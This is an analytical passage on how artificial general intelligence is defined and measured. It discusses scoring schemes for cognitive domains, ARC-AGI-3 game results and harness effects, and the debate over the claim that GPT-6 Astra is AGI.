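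Developers compensate by giving models very long inputs or files to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long inputs are expensive and inadequate for work that takes days or weeks. OpenAI has since improved on these workarounds in its Codex software, where GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when it reaches the limit on how much text it can take in at once, and can search the earlier text for details it didn't write down.

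Under the definition, such notes probably count as an external tool. This seems too strict for judging whether a system can do a job, since a forgetful accountant with an excellent diary can still do good work. But notes are better for preserving facts than for building skill. A chess player who reads notes on old games doesn't get all the benefit of having played them. In July 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI's tests with a complex board game suggested that AI still struggles to learn from experience.

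In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but other tests give some indication of how GPT-6 Astra would score. GPT-5 missed the single point for adapting to unstated rules. Astra would probably earn it, given its results on unfamiliar games in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra is less certain to earn the four points for not making up facts, which require a hallucination rate below 5% on a factual quiz without web search. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's hallucination rate on a different factual test was 51%, much lower than its predecessor's 92% but possibly still too high to earn any of the four points.

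Astra could miss points that GPT-5 earned. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists text and images as the model's inputs and only text as its output. Auditory processing is worth ten points and auditory working memory another two, so Astra couldn't score above 88% without a separate speech system.

### What a zero does to the average

Adding up the domain scores lets a system make up for a weakness in one domain with strengths in others. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no memory storage, so they recommend reporting the score for each domain along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati, proposes replacing the average.

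As percentages, GPT-5's ten domain scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic and geometric means are very different:

arithmetic mean = 570 / 10 = 57

geometric mean = (90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

The geometric mean is zero only because the memory storage score is zero. The other nine domains have similar arithmetic and geometric means, 63 and 58. Raising memory storage from 0 to 30, an improvement that Fourati also simulates, would increase the arithmetic mean from 57 to 60 and the geometric mean from 0 to 54.

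Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 because he replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. With the profile above, a replacement score of 0.0001% gives a geometric mean of 15%, 0.01% gives 24%, and 1% gives 39%. No memory test is precise enough to tell these replacement scores apart, so the 16% is mostly a result of the number he chose.

Fourati's preferred measure is less sensitive. It uses a family of averages,

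M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest domains. Averaging M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. With a true zero for memory storage, GPT-5 would still get about 22%.

Fourati supports this measure by pointing out that 24% is closer than 58% to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because a model's score on a benchmark depends on how hard the designers made the questions. An easier set of puzzles would have favored the arithmetic mean.

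The better argument for a strict average is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and a long project needs long-term memory, so a very weak ability can hold back the rest. But this isn't equally true of all ten domains. A professor who has been blind from birth would score zero for visual processing and therefore have a geometric mean of zero, an absurd measure of the professor's general intelligence. The need for memory in long projects justifies requiring a minimum memory score, but not multiplying all ten scores together.

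Many of the zeros within domains also mean only that a model missed a pass mark. A system that hallucinates on 6% of quiz questions gets the same zero out of four as one that hallucinates on 90%. Fourati applies the geometric mean inside each domain as well, which treats these zeros as a complete lack of ability. GPT-5's auditory score then falls from 60% to nearly zero, even though the model earned full marks for transcribing speech.

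### One general factor or several

A single score is more informative if abilities rise and fall together, as they tend to in people. One statistical factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of cognitive tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looks for a similar factor in AI models, using the published results of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Among the 19 models with results on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, this combination accounted for 90% of the variation.

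This is partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure was 77%, still higher than is usual for people. Krakauer also cites an earlier analysis of 591 models in which one factor accounted for about 66%.

The "fall" in the title is less certain. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones. The last group includes models that reason at length before answering, and Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialized, but acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. Saturation could also lower the percentage, because when every model scores close to the maximum, more of the remaining variation is noise. Across all 22 models with results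 on these four benchmarks, the general factor still accounted for 93%.

Krakauer also removed the general factor. Most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer treats as a sign of hidden specialization. However, when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a factor, removing it automatically makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25. The benchmarks that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Simple arithmetic word problems correlated with coding, and competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science. *A Definition of AGI* puts both kinds of mathematics in one domain, following the theory of human abilities. Machine abilities may therefore not divide up the way human ones do, though a sample of 19 models can only hint at this.

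A general factor also can't show which abilities all models lack, because it describes only the differences between models. If every model scores zero for memory storage, those scores don't vary and can't affect the factor, so a group of models could have a perfect general factor even though none of them can store new memories.

Newer results are consistent with a strong general factor and some specialization. Epoch AI's capabilities index has separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

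| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | not given | not given |

These figures come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (September 2026). Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The six-point gap between Astra's two specialized scores is larger than its four-point general lead over Sol, so a software company that chose a model by general score alone could easily choose the wrong one. The two companies' models had differed in this way before. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had done better at software engineering than their general scores predicted. Claude's weakness in mathematics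 had nearly disappeared in the latest models it covered. The index compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them matches a human expert.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The framework that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026 also has ten parts, but they differ from those in *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks and colleagues. Huxiu lists the DeepMind faculties as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), executive function, problem solving and social cognition. Mathematics and general knowledge are not separate faculties, although together they account for 20 of the 100 points in the Hendrycks definition. Social cognition is a full faculty, whereas the Hendrycks definition gives only two points for understanding other people's beliefs and intentions. A model that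 is excellent at mathematics but poor at understanding people would therefore look better under the Hendrycks definition, even if both teams tested it perfectly.

Google DeepMind's plan to report a percentile for each faculty avoids the dispute over averages and preserves differences that a pass mark hides. A model that improved from the 10th to the 45th percentile on Raven's puzzles would score no higher under the Hendrycks definition, but its percentile would show the improvement. Huxiu reports that Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the weakest existing measures.

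Google DeepMind initially judged the best models to be better than most people at mathematics, recalling facts and recognizing patterns. It judged them worse than ordinary people at learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and reading social situations. The two teams categorized cognitive abilities differently, but both found a serious weakness in learning from experience, which makes that finding more credible.

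### Passing one kind of test and failing the other

A system could pass expert task tests and do badly on a test of human abilities. GDPval gives a model all the files it needs for each task, so a model that forgets everything afterward isn't penalized. A text-only system could also match experienced tax accountants and still score zero on hearing. Some of these failures matter much more than others. Forgetting clients would be a serious problem for an accountant, but drawing circles slowly with a computer mouse, which the speed domain tests, would not.

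Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialized professional knowledge, and they don't intend their score to predict automation. A system with full marks could therefore do worse than the professionals in all 44 GDPval occupations, as a bright new graduate probably would. The graduate is still generally intelligent, because with enough training they could enter many of those occupations.

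A score of 100% wouldn't guarantee that a machine could master a profession or complete a long project. The memory tests check whether a system retains a story, a procedure or a user's preferences for up to about a week, which is much easier than mastering a profession over several years. Planning is worth one point, and its tests include arranging a trip to three cities and stacking blocks in the right order. None of the tests requires a long series of tasks that depend on one another, so a perfect score would be good evidence of broad ability but weak evidence that a system could reliably finish a month-long project.

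A short test can support broad conclusions about a person because human abilities are correlated. Someone who does well on Raven's puzzles will probably do well on many tests they haven't taken. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this may not hold for AI. They in effect use the theory of human abilities as a checklist, and they weight the domains equally because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine.

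The checklist is useful because it includes abilities that vocational tests omit, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. Davis warned that examiners leave out whatever every human candidate can do. But a list of human abilities is less likely to reveal weaknesses that people don't have. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed by 37 points when the software that delivers the questions changed, and no intelligence test for humans checks for that.

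## ARC-AGI-3 and the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks

Tests of job performance and cognitive abilities mostly measure what a system can already do. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task doesn't show intelligence, because a developer with enough training data can raise that skill to almost any level. A company that buys a million completed tax returns might train a model to prepare returns as well as an accountant does, but the model may be no better than before at learning anything else.

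ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet later co-founded, applies this argument to definitions of AGI based on automating most economically valuable work. It calls such automation a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence", because developers can "buy" skill with data. The argument matters little if the question is only whether machines can do the work, as in Nilsson's employment test and OpenAI's charter, but it matters a lot for inferring that a system could also learn jobs that don't exist yet.

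### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

Suppose two accountants move to a country with unfamiliar tax laws. One prepares returns correctly after ten practice cases and the other after a thousand. Both then get the same mark on an exam. Most people would say the first accountant learned more quickly. Chollet would also call that accountant more intelligent, because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

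His definition has four main variables. Scope is the range of tasks under consideration. Priors are what the system brings to a task before it starts learning, such as an accountant's knowledge of arithmetic. Experience is the practice and data it then gets. Generalization difficulty is how much the tasks it must finally do differ from those it practiced on. In simplified form, for systems that reach the same level of skill,

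intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Two systems might each start with priors worth 10 units of information and face equally difficult generalization. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 90, the first is five times as intelligent by this formula (1/20 compared with 1/100). The full definition measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, and nobody can calculate them exactly for a large AI model. Testers therefore have to control them by choosing tasks that need very little prior knowledge and that nobody has practiced.

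*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. This seems right, since a mathematician who learned slowly at school and then proved a great theorem is surely intelligent. But Chollet doesn't need his full definition of intelligence to make the narrower point that a test of skill alone can't distinguish a fast learner from a well-prepared one.

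### How training data caught up with the puzzles

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of colored grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, then has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds.

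*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the third version, describes how a developer could prepare a model even for these puzzles by having it invent millions of similar ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as numbers. The model's reasoning referred to the correct color for each number, although nobody had mentioned ARC or told it which color each number stood for.

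### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

The designers allowed only knowledge they expect everyone to have, such as that objects persist when something covers them, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects act with intent. They excluded numbers, letters and conventions like green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. If so, the games probably had too much in common.

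Each game starts with an easy level that teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The 25 public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), which describes an AI system that learns the games by writing programs. Another 110 games are private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics, so practicing on the public games should help less.

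ARC Prize paid members of the public to try the games and kept only those that at least two out of ten people completed. When it reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game can be solved by some people, though a typical person might well fail several. The participants had no special training, and none could be experts because nobody had seen the games before, so ARC-AGI-3 compares AI beginners with human beginners. The learning is also brief, since successful human attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, between the one-minute and one-hour tasks on Ngo's scale.

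### Counting actions

A player who tries every possible move may eventually win without understanding anything. ARC-AGI-3 therefore scores how many actions the player needs, including those spent on exploring. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI takes, its score for the level is

S = (h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above 100% for beating the baseline. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it gets 25%. If it needs 100, it would get 1%, though in practice the testers stop a run at five times the human number to save money. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck, just as METR's human times leave out failed attempts.

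Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. An AI that completes the first four levels as efficiently as the human baseline but never finishes the fifth gets 67%. An AI that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. That seems harsh if the aim is to find out whether the AI can learn the game at all.

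*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score does not reflect how long a system reasons or how much computing it does between moves. ARC Prize acknowledges that it could have measured time, computing or data instead. Counting actions is a reasonable way to compare people with machines, because it shows how much contact with a new situation the learner needed. But it covers only the experience part of Chollet's formula. A model trained on much of the internet starts a game with far more prior knowledge than a person has, even if the designers have tried to make that knowledge useless.

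### From under 1% to saturation

At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the 55 private games for commercial models with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the "provider adapter". Both harnesses give the model the same games and controls, but they differ in what they keep from one move to the next.

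During a game, the harness sends the model the current grid, the model reasons privately and replies with an action, and the harness sends the next grid in a separate request. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes, and its private reasoning is lost. The provider adapter preserves that reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long, so the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it replies.

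| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the adapter but matters a great deal with the standard harness, where a little reasoning is worse than none. This is possibly because Astra does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which it keeps, when it has no private reasoning, while at low effort some of that thinking moves into private reasoning and is lost. The adapter's 96.7% without reasoning also suggests that much of its advantage comes from preserving a continuous history of the game.

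The adapter runs were also cheaper, because a model needs less computing when it doesn't have to work everything out again. The 99.9% result cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% result.

### Which score counts

ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust special harnesses. Before the release, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Some of the intelligence behind the higher score came from the people who built the harness, and it didn't transfer to the other game.

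The provider adapter is different, because it contains no advice about the games and worked on nearly all of the private ones. It uses features available to any developer through OpenAI's programming interface, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges. It is also closer to the conditions of the human tests, in which participants had no notepad but could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. 99.9% is therefore the fairer measure of what Astra can learn. ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness, and it now reports both results.

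Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so it is not directly comparable with Astra's 99.9%, although news coverage often set the two scores side by side. The Next Web gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison, which is still a large improvement. Sol might also have done much better with an adapter. The Decoder reports that OpenAI claimed Sol could beat Opus 5 if it kept its reasoning and condensed old context, which would mean a score above 30%. According to The Next Web, Opus 5 later cleared every level using a harness built by Nvidia.

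Models may therefore have been better at learning than their low scores in early 2026 suggested. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* gives another possible reason for the low scores in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". A model that receives a picture as 4,096 numbers may fail because it can't perceive the game properly. ARC Prize had argued that perception wasn't the obstacle, since Opus 4.6 could play well when given the right strategy, but its evidence came from only one game.

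By November, about eight months after the benchmark's release, models from three companies had saturated it, with scores close to Astra's best. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The page doesn't list the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the adapter run, so the newer scores may depend on an adapter too.

### Fewer actions than people

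In its maximum-effort run with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines learned to finish the games. Instead, it found that the best models tend either to miss the point of a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. If that holds for the standard harness, Astra's 62.7% there mostly reflects levels it never finished. (It could in principle have got the same score by finishing every level with 26% more actions than people.)

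In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. Human players had no such tools, so the experiment isn't a fair comparison with them, but it shows a model forming and testing ideas about an unfamiliar world.

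Astra needed less experience than a person but cost more. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, roughly 27 times the $12.78 or so that ARC Prize paid its human participants for each game they attempted, before small bonuses.

ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said at the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't establish this. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas a new business has neither. ARC Prize replaces its test whenever a machine passes it. This fits its stated aim of measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, because a test that every leading model passes can no longer measure that gap.

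### What remains of Chollet's objection

Before September, a critic could point to a model that did expert work on GDPval but scored under 1% on simple games, and conclude that its skill came only from the data its developers had supplied. GPT-5.5 fit that description closely. Astra does well at professional tasks and also learns new games in fewer moves than people need, which makes it harder to argue that its expert skill shows no ability to learn.

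Chollet's argument could also apply to the games, because a developer could generate thousands of similar ones and train on them, as ARC Prize believes happened with the puzzles. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't discuss this possibility. There is some reason to suspect it, since Astra improved on the games but scored no higher than Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index. But a real improvement in exploring and remembering could produce the same pattern, because most of the tests in such an index supply all the information a model needs. Testing Astra on unfamiliar tasks in a completely different format, such as a spoken negotiation with secret rules, would help settle the question.

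The more important limit is that Astra doesn't keep what it learns from one game to the next. The standard harness carries notes between levels only within a single game, and playing doesn't change the model itself, so after 55 games Astra starts the next one exactly as it started the first. People in the tests tried about nine games in a session, so by the last one they at least knew what such games tend to be like.

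ARC-AGI-3 can't show how much lasting learning matters, because its designers wanted every game to be new and made sure that remembering one would be of little use in another. In most work, what people learn on one task helps them with later ones. An accountant who has spent a season learning how a client keeps records, for example, expects to use that knowledge the next year. A better test would bring back a game's mechanics after a week of other games and check whether the player needed fewer actions than the first time.

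### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Some researchers want to abandon broad performance as a goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the modern AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that AGI is the wrong target because not even humans are general. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program, and that people think he is good because they compare him with other people. Evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, and people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive the tasks they are unable to do.

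Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and find the popular ones fail. *A Definition of AGI* is inconsistent because it calls human abilities general. The Levels of AGI definition isn't feasible because no system with finite resources could perform so well at so many tasks. OpenAI's charter definition can't be assessed because a tester would need an ever-growing set of tasks. Even Chollet's definition is inconsistent, because he admits that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".

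They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. The proposal is close to Chollet's, but he wants to compare machines with people, whereas they think human performance is at most a useful reference point in the early stages.

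The objection about consistency is mostly about the meaning of "general". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains could in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with limited time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, and a criterion can require expert work across a wide range of tasks without implying that the range is unlimited.

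Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case against feasibility on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But most possible problems have no pattern, and the problems in human jobs are a very unusual selection. Drafting a contract and planning a budget, for example, both involve language, arithmetic and an understanding of what people want. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, but warn that it can hurt when the tasks compete. Krakauer found that AI models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which suggests that the helpful effect is strong, at least for work with text.

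Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a list of tasks can never be complete, but SAI has the same problem. Nobody can check how fast a system adapts to every task, so a tester would still have to choose a sample. The definition also covers only tasks with "utility", a term they deliberately leave undefined. The comparison with people depends on how speed is measured, too. Astra learns ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people do, but at a much higher dollar cost.

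SAI also keeps performance in the definition. The system has to become better than humans, which is a higher standard than matching experts, and it now has to do so quickly. The SAI paper's main example of the benefits of specialization, the protein-folding program AlphaFold, meets only the performance requirement. It is superhuman at its one task, but people designed and trained it for that task, and it can't learn another by itself.

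### Learning on the job

A defender of the expert-level criterion can reply that a long and varied enough sequence of tasks already tests learning. Over a year, an accountant deals with new clients, a change in the tax law and unfamiliar software. No developer can prepare a model for all of these, so a system that reliably matched experts for the whole year would have to learn as it went. Nilsson had this in mind when he wanted his office robot to work for a year without reprogramming.

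The reply works only if the sequence contains things the developer couldn't have known about, and if nobody retrains the system partway through. Later tasks must also depend on earlier ones without repeating the necessary information. GDPval doesn't meet this last condition, so a system could get an excellent score on it without learning anything from one task to the next.

Even with a suitable sequence, a tester who looks only at the total score can miss a failure to learn. Suppose an expert gets 95% of a year's tasks right, and one task in twenty depends on something that came up earlier in the year. A system that fails all of those tasks but makes no other mistakes also gets 95%. The tester would have to score those tasks separately, or check whether the system does its twelfth monthly report faster and with fewer errors than its first.

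Short tests of learning will remain useful even if someone builds such a sequence, because they can produce results before a model's successor appears. At the median pace of successful attempts, a person could play through all 55 private games used to test Astra in about seven and a half hours. A year-long trial that started when Astra came out would still be running in the summer of 2027, but ARC Prize's results list Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, only 11 weeks after Astra.

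## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which made the chips used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Neither said what result would have shown that Astra wasn't AGI.

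### What the speakers meant

Brockman made the claim with varying confidence. The Next Web (2026) quotes him as saying, "I think we're there." He sounds more tentative in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), where he expects people to look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", possibly to Astra. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor.

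In the same interview, Brockman came closest to giving a criterion when he said the real question is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He considers it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself. This is closer to Chollet's view of intelligence than to OpenAI's charter, whose definition of AGI doesn't mention learning.

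But at the launch he stressed computer use. Until recently, a developer usually had to write a connector before an AI could work with a piece of software, and some software didn't support one. Astra can look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard, so in principle it can attempt almost anything a person does at a computer. This ability doesn't establish that it can do those tasks as well as an expert.

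Huang's post also mentioned that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after he deleted a post that put the number at 300,000 (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). The size of a training run doesn't show what a system can do. This was Huang's second declaration of AGI that year, and according to TechSpot (2026), both sounded like attempts to sell more chips. He made the first on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he meant an AI that could run a company, according to Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'*. If that first declaration was right, AGI already existed before Astra.

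Others at OpenAI were more reserved. According to Information Age, chief executive Sam Altman had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term". On the day of Huang's post, the company's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The same day, the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* that an OpenAI executive put the company 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. That executive and Brockman can't both be right unless they mean different things by AGI. OpenAI had little need to agree on a position because its payments to Microsoft no longer depended on one.

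### AGI Society's comparison

On September 10, AGI Society, which publishes AGI research, compared Astra's public results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. Its premise was that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

The older proposals vary widely. Turing's imitation game tests conversation. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. In the coffee test, a robot must enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, and in the Robot Student Test, it must take university classes alongside people and earn a degree. Others include Nilsson's employment test and the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which measures how well an agent adapts to automatically generated environments. Newer proposals include ARC-AGI, METR's time horizons, the Levels of AGI scale, and benchmarks for Atari games, robots, scientific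 discovery and driving.

Astra had many test results in reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. With tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test. Most of these figures came from OpenAI, but ARC Prize ran its own evaluation on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

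There were no direct results for other proposed abilities. A model that produces only text can't make coffee or drive unless someone connects it to a robot or a car. This gap matters a lot under Nilsson's test, which includes the job of dishwasher, but very little under the Levels of AGI scale, which doesn't require physical skill.

AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with another system's work. Within days of the claims, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof. Astra then formalized it, rewriting it so that a computer could check it, and the check confirmed that the proof was correct. Readers of both announcements could easily conclude that Astra had solved the problem. Formalizing the proof is still impressive, but it takes different skills from finding it.

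For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, however, the comparison itself relies on "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier OpenAI models. This is easier to justify because a new model usually keeps its predecessor's abilities, although Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 than Opus 4.6 did.

Because the charter's definition uses the plural "systems", OpenAI might be able to count the achievements of all its models together. But those achievements wouldn't support Huang's claim, which is about Astra alone.

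### OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench

OSWorld 2.0 tests how well an agent completes tasks in ordinary computer software. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%.

The 72.6% is Astra's score on the offline set, which leaves out tasks that need the internet. As with Agents' Last Exam, the score includes credit for partly completed tasks, so Astra may have completed far fewer than 72.6% of the tasks in full.

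AutomationBench more closely resembles the task sequences in the expert-level criterion. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, describes it as a test of chaining multi-step automation tasks. Astra scored 41.4%, compared with 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 18.1% for Sol.

Suppose a typical task had ten steps, each equally likely to succeed, and the agent had to get all ten right. A score of 41.4% would then mean that Astra succeeded at about 91.6% of individual steps, up from 84.3% for Sol, even though it failed most of the tasks. To complete 90% of the tasks, it would need to get about 99% of steps right, or make roughly an eighth as many errors.

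OpenAI's tables don't include a human score for either test, so Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench doesn't show whether it is at expert level. An expert might get 95% or 50%. The results do show rapid progress, since Astra more than doubled Sol's score.

### Ten tasks, eight needed

Gary Marcus, a scientist and noted skeptic of generative AI, cited a stricter checklist in his response to Huang. He had written it with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage chose ten very different tasks, and AI must do at least eight for Brundage to win. The judges have broad discretion and the bet is still open, so the verdicts below are only a reading of the public evidence on Astra.

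| Task | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | accepts text and images but not sound | unmet without a separate speech system |
| Read a new novel and explain what the text only implies | near-perfect recall of details from very long texts | untested |
| Write short biographies without made-up facts | a 51% hallucination rate on a factual test | untested with sources to hand |
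| Learn almost any new video game within hours | mastered the simple games in ARC-AGI-3 | partly met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | praise from a legal software company | untested |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 53.3% on the main set of FrontierCode, a coding test | probably unmet |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | none | untested |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | none | untested |
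| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little human help | helped to improve results on prime numbers | unmet |
| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | formalized the Navier–Stokes proof | probably met |

With three tasks unmet, Astra can't reach eight even if it succeeds at every untested one. Even if the verdict on coding is wrong, Astra would still need to write both a Pulitzer-caliber book and an Oscar-caliber screenplay to reach eight.

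Three of the ten tasks require prize-caliber work, so a system that did everything else would score seven and fail. Readers who commented on the bet objected that hardly any human could do these three, so the checklist tests for something beyond AGI. The objection is fair, because a person who could follow films, learn games, write briefs and program well would be generally intelligent even without a Nobel Prize. Failing the checklist is therefore weak evidence against AGI, though passing it would be strong evidence in favor.

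Another reader pointed out that the bet sets no minimum success rate. A system could produce one legal brief with no invented cases by luck, but a lawyer has to file good briefs consistently to keep their job. The word "reliably" appears in the coding task but not in most of the others.

### The Metaculus definition

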